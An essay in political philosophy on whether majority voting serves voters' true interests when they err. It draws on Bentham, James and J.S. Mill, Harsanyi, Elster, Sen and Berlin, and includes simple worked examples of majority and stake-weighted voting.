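# Does majority judgment track voters' true interests when voters are ignorant or mistaken?

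## The question and what counts as a true interest

Under majority rule, the option that more than half of those voting support wins. One old argument for it is that people vote for what is good for them, so the winning option is good for most of them. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, defended democracy in roughly this way, and John Stuart Mill, who grew up among Bentham's followers, came to doubt the argument. People vote for what they *believe* is good for them, and they can be wrong. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have since tried to work out how much harm these errors do and when they cancel out.

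Suppose a policy would benefit 60 people in an electorate of 100 and harm the other 40. If everyone correctly judges how it would affect them and votes accordingly, it passes by 60 to 40. If 15 of the 60 wrongly think it will hurt them, it loses by 55 to 45, even though it would benefit a majority. If 10 of the 40 also wrongly think it will help them, it passes by 55 to 45. Twenty-five people, rather than 15, have now voted against their own interests, but the outcome is the same as if everyone had voted correctly.

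A person stands to gain or lose from a policy, forms a belief about that, and votes, and the count turns the votes into a decision. This process can fail in several ways. A voter may misjudge her interest, as in the example, or judge it correctly but vote on other grounds, such as concern for her neighbours or the country. The count also ignores how much each voter stands to gain or lose, so a policy that slightly benefits 60 people and ruins 40 passes as easily as one that greatly benefits 60 and slightly harms 40. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* (1998), Ross Harrison raises this as a difficulty for defending majority rule as a way of maximising happiness.

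In the last version of the example, the policy kept its majority because a quarter of each group erred, so mistakes among the 60 who stood to gain were partly offset by mistakes among the other 40. If a share *e* of each group errs, the policy gets 60(1 − *e*) + 40*e* = 60 − 20*e* votes, which stays above 50 as long as *e* is less than one half. If only the people who stand to gain make mistakes, the policy gets 60(1 − *e*) votes and loses its majority once 10 of the 60, or one in six, are wrong.

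Ignorance of the facts may lead a voter to err in either direction, whereas a systematic mistake pushes many voters the same way. For example, Harrison notes that people are often thought to discount the future too severely, preferring a small benefit now to a larger one later. If so, an electorate will lean towards the short term, and its mistakes will not offset one another. But ignorance can also push voters the same way, because people who know nothing about a policy may all make the same guess, based on the same slogan or newspaper.

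How often voters' biases lean in one direction is disputed. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann, two defenders of majority voting, have argued that people with no information and no leanings would vote at random, and that it is hard to see how people in general could do worse than that. Schamberger (2021), in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, replies that racism or sexism, for example, could make an electorate's judgment on some matters worse than a coin toss. He grants that biases would do no damage if about as many voters leaned each way, but says that only research on the particular case can establish whether they do.

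Whether the 45-to-55 vote was a failure at all depends on what voting is for. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin 2001) describes two positions in their pure forms. On an epistemic account of democracy, there is a fact about which outcome is best, independent of how the group decides, and a good voting rule tends to find that outcome. On a procedural account, there is no such fact, and an outcome is right because the right procedure produced it. An epistemic democrat would therefore object to the 45-to-55 result even if the ballot was free and the count honest, but a pure proceduralist would not. Many people hold an intermediate view, that a fair vote can produce a bad law and still give citizens a reason to obey it. List and Goodin note that when there are only two options, almost everyone on either side recommends majority voting, though for different reasons.

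Whether majority judgment tracks voters' true interests is an epistemic question, and answering it requires a standard of success that is in place before anyone votes. ("Majority judgment" here means the verdict that more than half of the voters support, not the voting method of that name, in which voters grade each candidate.) The example's claim that the policy "benefits" 60 people assumes such a standard.

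### Three standards of interest

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of a person's interests into three families. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. A slightly different division, by how far a person can be wrong about their own interests, is more useful for thinking about voters.

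The least demanding standard is present preference, by which a person's interest is to get what they now prefer, judging by what they choose and say. Most economists work with something like it, and it has democratic appeal because nobody has to judge anyone else's wants. It also makes voters nearly infallible, since the only mistakes they can make are about how to get what they want. If a woman cares more about quiet than about money, then quiet serves her interest, and no one can tell her that her ranking is wrong. But she may vote against a bypass because she thinks it will bring traffic to her street, when it would take traffic away.

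John Harsanyi, an economist who did much to rebuild utilitarianism on the idea of preference, gives a medical case with the same structure in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. Ron has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment and medicine B would be quite ineffective, but Ron believes B is better and asks for it. Harsanyi says that Ron is mistaken, and most people would agree, because Ron wants B only to get well. If we took present preferences entirely literally, we would have to count his request as one more preference to satisfy, and even this request would not count as a mistake. Applied to elections, the literal reading makes the question trivial, because each voter's interest would be whatever the voter voted for and the majority would get what is good for it by definition.

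Harsanyi's own standard was informed preference. In an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew every relevant fact, always reasoned carefully, and were in the frame of mind best suited to rational choice. Harsanyi held to a principle of preference autonomy, on which only a person's own wants can finally settle what is good for that person, and he thought his standard respected it. On his view, to say that someone wants something bad for them is to say that the want conflicts with their deeper wants.

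The philosopher Peter Railton framed the same idea as advice. He compares an ordinary person, A, with A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete, vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings. In the passage that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes, A's good is what A+ would want A to want, supposing that A+ were to be in A's actual condition. It does not depend on what A+ wants for himself, and this distinction matters for politics. A+ knows everything, so he has no use for warning labels on medicines. If A's interests were just the wants he would have with full information, he would have no interest in labels either. But A+ would want labels for the uninformed A, so they do count among A's interests. Loeb (1995) calls full-information theories enormously popular and discusses Richard Brandt's version alongside Railton's. Brandt counted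 desires as rational if they would survive maximal criticism by facts and logic.

Nobody can observe an informed preference directly. Harsanyi called it a theoretical construct, and political scientists have to estimate statistically how people would vote if they knew more.

The remaining standard is objective good. Some things, usually said to include health, freedom and knowledge, serve a person even if she doesn't want them now and wouldn't want them after any amount of instruction. Sen and Williams give a reason to adopt this standard. A person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage or experience to desire freedom, but freedom can still be valuable. For the purposes of voting, happiness theories can be grouped roughly with this standard, because what would make a life happiest is a matter of fact, and a voter who sincerely wants something else can be wrong about it.

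The line between informed preference and objective good is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Ideal Decisions* (2005), a short post on Railton, raises a version of the puzzle in Plato's *Euthyphro*: is something in my interest because my ideal self would choose it, or would he choose it because it is in my interest? Informed preference is its own standard if the choice makes the thing good, but only very strong evidence of objective good if the ideal self detects what was already good. Railton's terms add to the confusion. According to Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Railton uses "objective interests" for what A's ideal self, A+, would want for A, even though this depends entirely on desire.

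### Where the standards disagree

For many votes, the choice of standard hardly matters. A man who misreads a tax table and votes for the plan that leaves him poorer has made a mistake about means. Even someone who equates true interests with present preferences can say so, unless they take that standard literally. The choice matters more when people's wants are themselves in doubt.

In the fable, the fox cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in his chapter of the Sen and Williams volume, uses the fox to ask why anyone should judge a social arrangement by how well it satisfies people who have adjusted their wants to fit it. A planner who goes by preferences sees no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox does not want them, even though he stopped wanting them because he could not have them. Elster calls preferences adaptive when people adjust them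 without realizing it, to relieve the frustration of wanting what they cannot have. The term excludes the preferences of a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want little, and of someone whose rulers have set out to make him want little. Adaptive preferences also tend to reverse when circumstances do, which is how Elster distinguishes them from changes due to learning.

Elster tentatively proposes a test: when the options open to a person change, their ranking of those options may become more or less definite, but it should not reverse. A fox who turns away from grapes has no reason to start preferring strawberries to raspberries if he used to prefer raspberries. Elster's grimmer example is a free man who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard there, but who, once imprisoned, comes to prefer being a guard even to being free.

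Elster's discussion of the Industrial Revolution in Britain shows the consequences for majority voting. He imagines a pre-industrial society whose members, by their own standards, could not be better off. Industrialization then gives people new wants. They would like more of its benefits than they have and are more frustrated than people were before, but they would not go back. If each society voted on which of the two to live in, each would choose its own, endorsing the conditions that shaped its wants. Present preferences give no grounds for calling either vote mistaken. Adding up satisfaction would favour the old society, where people were more content, but Elster rejects that answer too, arguing that a gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a loss of contentment.

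More information would not necessarily help. In the French version of the fable, the fox falsely believes the grapes are too green, and evidence could correct him. But a fox who sees that the grapes are ripe and has stopped caring for them is not wrong about any fact. Elster concludes that a theory of informed preference can cover changes of taste that come from learning, but not those that come from habituation and resignation. Harsanyi's standard may therefore leave a resigned person's preferences unchanged.

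Amartya Sen drew a different lesson from the same phenomenon. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out that Elster describes a process and makes no claim about what is good for anyone. Sen worried that a person in desperate circumstances may have learnt to be pleased with little, which makes her contentment a bad measure of how well she is doing. He wrote that what seems feasible affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". This is an argument for judging how well people are doing by something closer to objective good, rather than by any mental state.

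Martha Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, describes a woman named Vasanti who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of what a wife puts up with. Eventually she left, and she now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Suppose that in the earlier years she had voted against a law on domestic violence because she thought such things were nobody else's business. By any plausible list of objective goods, she would have been wrong. A defender of informed preference can plausibly agree, because Vasanti never liked the abuse and only later came to think she had a claim against it. The hard case is a woman who knows all the facts and alternatives and still says that this is how a marriage should be. Here the objective list and informed preference give different answers, and it is difficult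 to see what further fact could make them agree.

A smoker who votes on a cigarette tax raises another difficulty because he may want two incompatible things. He enjoys smoking and dreads quitting, but wishes he had never started. His purchases conflict with his regrets, so his present preferences don't clearly show where his interests lie. Harsanyi's view of drug addiction applies here too. He holds that the only way to find out a person's true interests is to rely on that person's own judgment after careful reflection on the facts. If the smoker decides that he would be better off stopping, and shows that he means it, for instance by seeking medical help, then stopping is his informed preference, even if he gives in to the next urge. If he decides after equally careful reflection to keep smoking, then that is his informed preference. Two smokers with the same medical records could therefore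 have opposite interests in the same tax. Harsanyi accepts this kind of divergence and mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think clearly in pain than be unable to think clearly.

Suppose instead that the smoker knows the odds exactly but does not care much about his life at seventy. He is not missing any facts, and it is not obvious that he has reasoned badly, though those who say that people discount the future too severely would call this a mistake. Whether his vote against the tax is an error depends on whether careful reasoning includes giving due weight to all the years of one's life, and Harsanyi's definition leaves that open. An advocate of objective good who puts health on the list would call the vote an error. Some readers will see that as a strength of the objective standard, and others as a weakness.

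Full information can also change the person who receives it. Suppose a farm labourer votes against a scheme to move workers from poor farms to the city. Sen, in a passage that Elster quotes, observed that an initial reluctance to move does not imply a perpetual dislike, and after a few years the man may well be glad he went. Elster asks whether he has found out what city life is like or has just got used to it. Sending him back to the farm would help to tell. If he goes on preferring the city, he probably learnt something; if he soon prefers the farm again, he has only adapted to each place in turn. The test is rough, as Elster admits, because a preference formed by addiction would not reverse either. It seems natural to give more weight to people who have lived both lives, as John Stuart Mill did when he appealed to competent judges of pleasures. But Elster remarks that people brought up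 in town and country by turns would choose with better information and have "less substance as persons".

Railton's A+ raises the same problem on a larger scale. He has vivid knowledge of every life open to the labourer, including the scholar's and the banker's, and he may have come to care about things the labourer does not. It is therefore unclear why the vote that would please A+ should be the one that serves the labourer. One could hold the labourer's values fixed and correct only his factual beliefs. That would keep a stranger's tastes from determining his interests, but it would also preserve the resignation of the woman who has learnt to expect nothing. Rosati (1995), who calls theories of this type "Ideal Advisor" accounts, adds that not everything a person would want for herself with full information is part of her good. For example, she might want to sacrifice herself for others,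 which could be admirable without doing her any good.

### Who may correct a voter

If a voter can be wrong about her own interests, someone else can claim to know them better. Isaiah Berlin described how this claim can lead to oppression in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford. He accepted that it is possible, and at times justifiable, to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. Here the person doing the coercing claims only that the others would not resist if they were as rational and wise as he is. A stronger claim is that they are not really resisting, because a rational will or "real" self within them already wants what they are fighting off. Berlin warned that someone who believes this is in a position to ignore what people actually wish, and to bully, oppress and torture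 them on behalf of their real selves, while calling the result their freedom.

Berlin accepted that a man may not know what is good for him, and that forcing it on him may even benefit him. He objected to the further claim that the man has therefore chosen it. He called this a "monstrous impersonation", because it replaces what the man does choose with what he would choose if he were something he is not. A definition of informed preference does not make this mistake, since it only states what a person would want under certain conditions. But descriptions of informed preferences can shift from what a person would want to what he does want. Harsanyi first describes them as hypothetical, and a page later says that they can count as a person's actual preferences freed from the effects of factual error. In the vote of 100, 15 people voted no but would have voted yes had they understood the policy.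 An official who recorded their votes as yes would be falsifying the result, however good his information.

Adaptive preferences give a would-be guardian even more room to overrule people, because the objection is to their wants themselves. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist* (2011), a post published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, argues that Sen's use of the idea leans towards a dangerous form of paternalism. That is a fair worry about what officials might do with the idea, but it doesn't show that people who have resigned themselves to poor circumstances are well off.

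Berlin's warning is consistent with voters making mistakes, but it doesn't settle what follows from those mistakes. The philosopher David Estlund took up that question in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund objects to inferring "I should rule" from "I'm right about what the law should be". He replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If knowing best were enough, Catholics would have a right to govern everyone else as long as Catholic doctrine was correct. Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only where a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken, could accept the claim to expertise. He conjectures that no division of citizens into those who know and those who do not would meet this standard.

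In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replies that "because I know best", when true, is a more satisfactory ground for authority than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. The first point counts against the view that numbers alone confer authority, but it does not establish that knowledge alone is enough.

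In practice, people who cannot judge a policy may also be no better at judging which experts to trust. In a divided society they would pick different ones, so no expert would have a general claim on everyone's obedience, as *Authority and Expertise* argues. Experts may also be wrong about other people's lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the case that democratic decisions tend to rest on better information about citizens' interests than other decisions do, because so many citizens take part in making them. If that is right, the 15 voters who misjudged the policy count against majority rule only if someone can identify another arrangement that would make fewer mistakes about their interests.

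## Bentham's argument from self-interest to majority rule

Bentham's case for democracy compares arrangements in this way, and he came to it late. According to Schofield's *Utility and Democracy* (2006), he originally blamed the bad state of English law on the poor knowledge and judgment of legislators and lawyers, but from about 1804 he blamed their motives, because they profited from abuses they had the power to end. He began writing on parliamentary reform in 1809, at the age of 61, and published his *Plan of Parliamentary Reform* in 1817. His Constitutional Code, which he meant to suit any country, was still unfinished when he died in 1832. Advice might have been enough if rulers were merely ignorant, but if they knowingly kept up abuses for profit, someone had to be able to remove them.

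In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Government ought to produce the greatest happiness of the people it governs.
2. Each person, rulers included, mainly pursues his or her own happiness.
3. Each person is on the whole the best judge of that happiness.
4. Rulers whom nobody can check will therefore sacrifice other people's happiness to their own.
5. Power should therefore answer to the greatest number, who have no motive to sacrifice themselves.

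In *The Greatest Happiness of the Greatest Number*, from the introduction to the Code, Bentham says that government ought to aim at happiness, but he explains that this is his own wish and does not try to prove it. A reader who doesn't share the wish can stop there, or read on to find out which arrangements to oppose. Bentham wishes for everyone's happiness. He speaks of the "greatest number" only because one person's happiness can compete with another's, as when two people share a house with too little food to keep both alive.

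Bentham claims that "self-preference has place everywhere". On every occasion, he says, a person does what will add most to his own happiness "according to his view of the case, taken by him at the moment". The claim therefore allows that a person may be wrong about what will make him happiest.

To show that people should nevertheless look after themselves, Bentham imagines two adults, each entirely in charge of the other's happiness. If everyone lived like this, he argues, the human race would die out within months, because the person who felt hunger would never be the one deciding what to do about it. He makes exceptions for young children and for adults left helpless by infirmity. The argument supports the claim that people generally look after their own happiness better than anyone else would, even though they may often be wrong about it. James Mill, Bentham's ally and John Stuart Mill's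 father, seems to have gone further. The political theorist Terence Ball, in Liberty Matters' *Professor Peart’s Mill*, writes that Mill assumed without argument that each individual is "the best, perhaps even the only, judge" of his own interest. On that view, no vote could be called a mistake, just as when present preferences are taken literally.

Bentham's comparison of A and B is more convincing when voters report how they are doing than when they have to predict what a law will do to them. A knows that he is hungry and B does not, but A has no such advantage in working out what a duty on imported corn will do to the price of bread. He cares more than B does about getting the answer right, which gives him a reason to find out but does not guarantee that he will succeed.

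Bentham called an interest "sinister" when it set the happiness of a smaller number of people against that of the greatest number. Since he did not expect rulers to act against their own interests, he looked for ways to make those interests coincide with everyone else's. A constitution could set a stronger interest against the sinister one, or take away the ruler's power to act on the sinister one. Neither would work on an absolute monarch, because his subjects could not punish him or offer him a reward he did not already command.

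In the *Plan*, Bentham applied this to Britain. He called the king "Corruptor-General" because the king gave members of Parliament offices, pensions and peerages in return for their votes. Bentham accepted that rulers and people had some interests in common, but thought this did not protect the people. He compared them to a mail-coach contractor and his horses. The contractor feeds the horses as long as they can work, but too often works them to death.

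The remedy was to make the House of Commons depend on the people. In 1817 Bentham was willing to leave the executive to the king and his ministers, but in the Code he held that no monarchy could serve the greatest happiness. He thought a share in choosing the government helped protect the voter's own happiness, and Turner notes in *The Rise of Liberal Utilitarianism* that he wanted to extend it to the most helpless and indigent as well as the most powerful. On this view, a vote is useful even to someone who knows little about government, because it gives the people in power a reason to avoid hurting him.

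### How voters were to cope with ignorance

Bentham wanted voters to choose members of Parliament, not to decide policy themselves, and he judged any scheme of reform by how it affected the members' fitness. He divided fitness into three parts: probity, or the desire to promote the greatest happiness; intellectual aptitude, or the capacity to judge correctly; and active talent, or the capacity to do the work, such as proposing motions and making speeches. A farmer who did not know what a currency bill would do might still be able to tell whether his member was honest and hard-working.

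As Schofield shows, much of the *Plan* consists of measures to make this easier. Elections would be annual, so that voters could soon dismiss a member who displeased them. This would also cut the service a minister could buy from a corrupt member from seven years to one. Parliament would publish its debates, along with tables of each member's attendance, votes, speeches and excuses for absence. Bentham even suggested that members deposit money and get part of it back for each day they attended. Ministers could speak and answer questions in the Commons, but they could not vote. They could then inform the House's decisions, which Bentham called the influence of "understanding on understanding", but their votes, and those of other officeholders who depended on the king, would not decide the matter.

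Bentham thought the secret ballot essential. A tenant who voted in public might have to vote as his landlord wished, whatever his own view, and bribery was cheap. Bentham admitted that a few shillings would have been enough to buy his own vote. If the ballot was secret, a briber could not know whether he had got the vote he paid for. Secrecy protects voters from pressure, which helps those who already know what they want.

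Voters needed a free press to find out how they were governed. Bentham thought that only the press could expose abuses in every department at once, and that officials in every department therefore had an interest in suppressing it. He complained that English libel law, as the Chief Justice had set it out in 1804, let the courts punish anything that lowered public esteem for a man in power. Later, in constitutional proposals collected as *Securities against misrule and other constitutional writings for Tripoli and Greece* (1990), he relied on publicity to inform a "Public Opinion Tribunal", an informal body of citizens who would keep watch on officials. John Stuart Mill came to think that Bentham had taken public scrutiny too far and left officials no room for their own ideas of what was right.

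Bentham's 1809 scheme gave the vote to people who paid direct taxes and could pass a modest literacy test. The 1817 version widened the franchise but still excluded minors, on the ground that they could not use a vote to their own or anyone else's advantage. In the longer term, Bentham hoped education would help voters who could not follow this reasoning, and the Code provided for free public education.

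These measures reduce what a voter has to know, but voters can still misjudge a member. Attendance tables show whether he turned up but not whether his votes raised the price of bread, and a voter who blames him for a bad harvest will vote him out for something he did not cause. Harrison also points out in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy that when people are unequally informed about their interests, equal votes may serve some interests better than others. If landowners read the debates and labourers do not, a member has more to fear from the landowners, even though a labourer's vote counts as much as a landowner's.

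### James Mill's essay and its critics

James Mill made the argument briefly and much more confidently in *Government*, an 1820 essay for the Encyclopaedia Britannica. He argues that people want more than nature supplies, and that anyone who can will take what he wants from someone weaker. People set up a government to prevent this, but its members feel the same temptation and now have the power to act on it. Mill concludes that every reason for having a government is also a reason for restraining it.

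Mill considers the reply, which he associates with Hobbes, that it is better to be robbed by one man than by everybody. A single ruler or a small group might eventually have enough and leave people the rest. Mill answers that a ruler will always want more control over other people, because their actions are the chief means to anything he desires. He will therefore want more wealth to reward them and will want to instill more fear to make them obey. Mill concludes that the unfitness of an aristocracy to govern "rests on demonstration".

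In Mill's view, however, the community as a whole cannot intend its own harm. It "may act wrong from mistake", but people do not wish for their own misery. He objects to direct democracy on practical grounds, because a whole people cannot keep assembling without giving up work, and a crowd that size could not deliberate calmly. Even the members of a benefit club choose a committee. He therefore turns to representation, which he calls "the grand discovery of modern times".

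But he did not think everyone needed to be represented directly. In a passage that Liberty Matters quotes, he says people whose interests are "indisputably included" in those of others may lose the vote "without inconvenience". He was thinking of children and women. He thought children's interests were involved in their parents', and almost all women's in those of their fathers or husbands.

William Thompson attacked Mill's view that men could represent women in *Appeal of One Half the Human Race* in 1825, and the Whig writer Thomas Babington Macaulay followed him in the *Edinburgh Review* in 1829. Thompson objected that this view allowed one half of the human race to decide what was good for the other half. Mill himself had ridiculed the claim that a few gentlemen could represent the unenfranchised many. Letting men represent women also contradicts his premises. If people with power use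 it for themselves, husbands will too, and if each person is the best judge of her own interest, a wife is a better judge of hers than her husband is.

John Stuart Mill, who called the passage the worst his father ever wrote, defended the essay as an argument for parliamentary reform that had never claimed to be a scientific treatise. Ball rejects this defence because the elder Mill believed that reform needed a scientific basis and thought he was supplying one. A better utilitarian reply is to drop the exclusion, since the rest of the argument does not depend on it. Bentham came close to doing this. In 1809 he observed that women already voted for the directors of the East India Company, who governed 30 or 40 million people in India, and thought that women might vote for Parliament with as little danger. In the Code he supported votes for women in principle, but Turner notes that he thought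 the "contest and confusion" the proposal would cause was reason enough to put it off.

Macaulay also thought that Mill's argument against kings applied equally to the majority. If people with power rob whomever they can, a poor majority will rob the rich. Respecting property may be in the majority's long-term interest, but letting his subjects prosper is also in a despot's long-term interest, and Mill did not trust despots to look that far ahead. Bentham's side could cite the United States, where popular government had left property secure. According to one account that Schofield discusses, this example helped to make Bentham a radical. It is fair evidence against Macaulay's prediction, but it doesn't make Mill's deduction sound. If American voters left the rich alone, they either were more far-sighted than Mill's rulers or cared about something besides themselves, and Mill's premises give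 no reason to expect either.

Macaulay's remaining complaint was that the psychology was circular. If a person's "interest" is whatever he chooses to pursue, people pursue their interests by definition, and we cannot infer from this whether a king will rob his subjects. Bentham is open to this charge in places. When he asks himself why he wants the greatest happiness of all, he answers that a government with that aim would add most to his own happiness. But if a reformer's benevolence counts as self-preference, so must a benevolent king's, and we can no longer infer from a king's self-preference that he will misrule.

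Elsewhere on the same pages he makes a more careful claim, that self-regarding interest outweighs all other interests put together "in the general tenor of life". He adds that even if this were true of rulers in only a bare majority of cases, it would be enough to base a constitution on. This version could be false, so it is not circular, and it seems a sensible assumption about rulers who will control an army. But it makes the case for democracy only probable, which is less than Mill claimed. It also allows that voters may sometimes vote for something other than their own interests.

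### Small gains and large losses

Mill's claim that the community has no sinister interest holds at most for the community as a whole. A majority is only part of the community and can gain at the expense of the rest.

Suppose that a policy would give 51 people 1 unit of happiness each and take 3 units each from another 49. Everyone correctly judges how the policy would affect them and votes accordingly. The policy passes by 51 to 49, and total happiness changes by (51 × 1) − (49 × 3) = −96. If two of the 51 had wrongly thought that the policy would hurt them and voted no, it would have failed, and total happiness would have been 96 units higher.

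More generally, let *m* be the majority's share of the voters, *a* the average amount that each of its members has at stake, and *b* the average for the minority. If everyone votes correctly for his own interest, the majority's choice is also the one with the higher total when

*m* × *a* > (1 − *m*) × *b*, or equivalently *b*/*a* < *m*/(1 − *m*).

When the average stakes on the two sides are equal, the majority always has the larger total stake, however much the stakes vary within each side. When they are unequal, a majority of 51 per cent gives the wrong answer if the minority's average stake is more than about 1.04 times the majority's. The limit is 1.5 times for a majority of 60 per cent and 3 times for a majority of 75 per cent.

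If the stakes stay lopsided, gains and losses do not even out over many votes, even though people who lose today may win tomorrow. Someone with a 51 per cent chance of gaining 1 unit and a 49 per cent chance of losing 3 can expect to lose 0.96 units each time, so after a hundred such votes the average person would be 96 units worse off. Bargaining could help where the stakes are like money. The 49 people in the minority could pay each of the 51 in the majority 2 units to vote no, and would then lose about 2.1 units each instead of 3. But this is hard to arrange among millions of people, and harder still if the minority stands to lose its freedom of worship.

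The problem is easy to miss because the formula "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" can be read as an instruction to governments to please the majority. According to Burns's *Happiness and Utility*, Bentham used the formula in 1776, largely dropped it for decades, and then used it constantly from about 1820, when he was a committed radical. In 1831 he struck out "of the greatest number" from a declaration in the Code.

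Bentham's underlying principle was that each person's happiness counts equally, which is different from giving each person an equal vote. Turner quotes John Stuart Mill's explanation that one person's happiness counts exactly as much as another's when the two are "supposed equal in degree". In the example, the degrees of happiness are unequal, but equal votes don't reflect the difference.

Bentham had some reason to think that policies that benefited the majority would usually raise total happiness too. As he saw it, the many in his country paid for the pensions and sinecures of the few, and he accepted that an extra pound adds less to the happiness of a rich man than of a poor one. If he was right, abolishing a sinecure would benefit the majority and raise total happiness. He also held that legislators should put security, including security of property, before equality, which would rule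 out the worst things a majority might do to a minority. But a legislator who has to face the voters every year may find it hard to follow that principle when the majority wants something else.

A more direct solution is to weight the votes. In "Democracy and Proportionality" (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. In the example, the policy would then lose by 147 to 51. If the weights are exactly right and everyone votes for his own interest, a weighted vote between two options always picks the one with the higher total, because it adds up the same numbers.

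Some existing institutions roughly give more say to people with more at stake. A town decides where its own buses run, and a constitutional right can leave a decision to the one person who has nearly everything at stake in it. Exact weights would be much harder to set. Voters who report their own stakes have a reason to exaggerate, and even honest voters can be wrong about them. Under one person, one vote, a voter only has to know whether a tax is good or bad for him, but weighted votes also require him to know by how much. A man who thinks the tax will ruin him, when it will cost him a few shillings, would get far more votes than he should.

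## Mill's doubts about ordinary judgment

John Stuart Mill was educated by his father, James Mill, to carry on utilitarian reform, but he became one of Bentham's more searching critics. His essay *Bentham* appeared in the *London and Westminster Review* in August 1838, six years after Bentham's death and two after his father's. Mill praised Bentham's work on law very highly but thought his theory of government one-sided.

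According to Mill, a theory of government has to settle which authority it is good for people to live under, how to get them to obey it, and how to stop it from abusing its power. He thought Bentham had seriously addressed only the last question, by proposing to make rulers responsible to the numerical majority. Mill replied that even the majority's interest will not always coincide with everyone's. He also thought Bentham had taken for granted that it is good for people to live under the absolute authority of a majority of themselves, which still needed to be examined.

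Mill doubted the majority's judgment because he thought its members would be too much alike. He argued that most people in any society are unskilled manual labourers, who live and work in much the same way and so share the same "partialities, passions, and prejudices". He said he meant no disparagement and would say the same of a majority of shopkeepers or squires. In the vote of 100 people, when a quarter of each group erred, the errors did no harm because they partly offset one another. Members of a majority with a single outlook will tend to make the same errors, and the minority lacks the votes to correct them.

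Mill still thought that giving the majority the final say was less unjust than any alternative, but that a country also needed institutions to shelter a permanent opposition to the majority. He claimed that every country that had progressed for a long time had some kind of opposition, such as plebeians against patricians or freethinkers against clergy. He supported this sweeping claim by listing cases that fit, and did not look for countries that kept an opposition and declined anyway.

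### Two dangers

Mill returned to the problem 23 years later in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he describes two dangers. One is low intelligence in the representative body and in the public opinion that controls it. The other is class legislation, meaning government for the immediate benefit of the dominant class, to the lasting harm of the whole community.

Mill denied that democracies were especially prone to ignorance. In the chapter *Of the Infirmities and Dangers to Which Representative Government Is Liable*, he observed that hereditary kings had mostly been mediocre or worse once Europe became settled. Aristocracies had governed with sustained skill only where, as in Rome and Venice, a small body of men made public business their profession. He therefore saw a bureaucracy of trained officials as the serious rival to representative government. Officials accumulate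 experience, but Mill thought that routine eventually destroys bureaucracies. He said that Sir Rowland Hill could reform the British Post Office only because a popular government installed him there and made the department obey him.

Like Bentham, Mill wanted the people and their representatives to choose and watch those who govern, and to leave the skilled work to them. But he thought even watching takes some competence. An assembly that cannot judge ministers will dismiss good ones, keep bad ones and believe their excuses. A farmer doesn't need to understand a currency bill to notice that his representative never turns up, but he needs to know something about currency to judge whether a minister's excuse for the bill's failure is honest.

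### Apparent and real interest

Bentham had mostly looked for sinister interests among kings, ministers and other small groups. Mill applied the term to majorities. He doubted that a white majority would allow equal justice to a black minority, or that a Catholic majority would allow it to a Protestant minority, and he thought the danger would be the same if the groups changed places.

Mill was mainly concerned with rich and poor. He assumed that a poor majority would be intelligent enough to see that outright confiscation would hurt them too. But he thought they might put most or all of the taxes on property and large incomes, and raise those taxes freely to pay for projects meant to help labourers. Unskilled workers might ban piecework and other arrangements that let a better worker earn more. They might also try to raise wages by law, tax machinery that replaced labour, or shut out foreign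 goods. Mill called some of these results very natural, but would not say whether they were probable.

A Benthamite could reply that such measures would not be in the labourers' real interest, so a majority that understood its interests would reject them. Mill answered that kings also have a real interest in ruling justly over a rich and active people, but very few have acted on it. He wrote that what matters for people's conduct is "what they suppose" their interest to be, not what it is. Macaulay had made much the same point against James Mill, who trusted the majority to look further ahead than a despot would.

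Mill's examples cover different situations, and the voters in them are not always wrong about their own good. Suppose labourers vote for a tax on machinery and it leaves them poorer within a few years. They have misjudged the policy, and better information might have changed their votes.

But Mill also thinks it quite possible that such measures would serve the selfish interest of every labourer then alive. People would work and save a little less, and the harm might build up so slowly that an unskilled worker would hardly feel it in his lifetime. He compares this to the despotism of the Caesars. He says it greatly benefited the generation that saw it begin, by ending a civil war and curbing the abuses of provincial governors, but he blames it for the empire's slow decay afterwards. If he is right, Romans who welcomed Augustus were not mistaken about their own interests, though their descendants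 suffered for it. Mill seems to include the interests of members not yet born in a class's "real ultimate interest".

Mill's most difficult example is a man who beats his wife and ill-treats his children. Mill says it would be useless to tell this man that he would be happier living with them in kindness. He would be happier if he were the kind of person who could live like that, but he isn't, and it is probably too late for him to become one. As he is, he gets more out of domineering than he could get from their affection. On Harsanyi's standard of informed preference, it is not clear that the man is mistaken about his own good, since he might know all the facts and still want the same thing. To say that he is mistaken, one has to compare his life with the life he could have had with a different character.

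Labourers who misjudged the machinery tax could vote differently if they learned the facts about prices, but those facts wouldn't change the votes of people who gain at their grandchildren's expense or who don't care for the things that would make them happiest.

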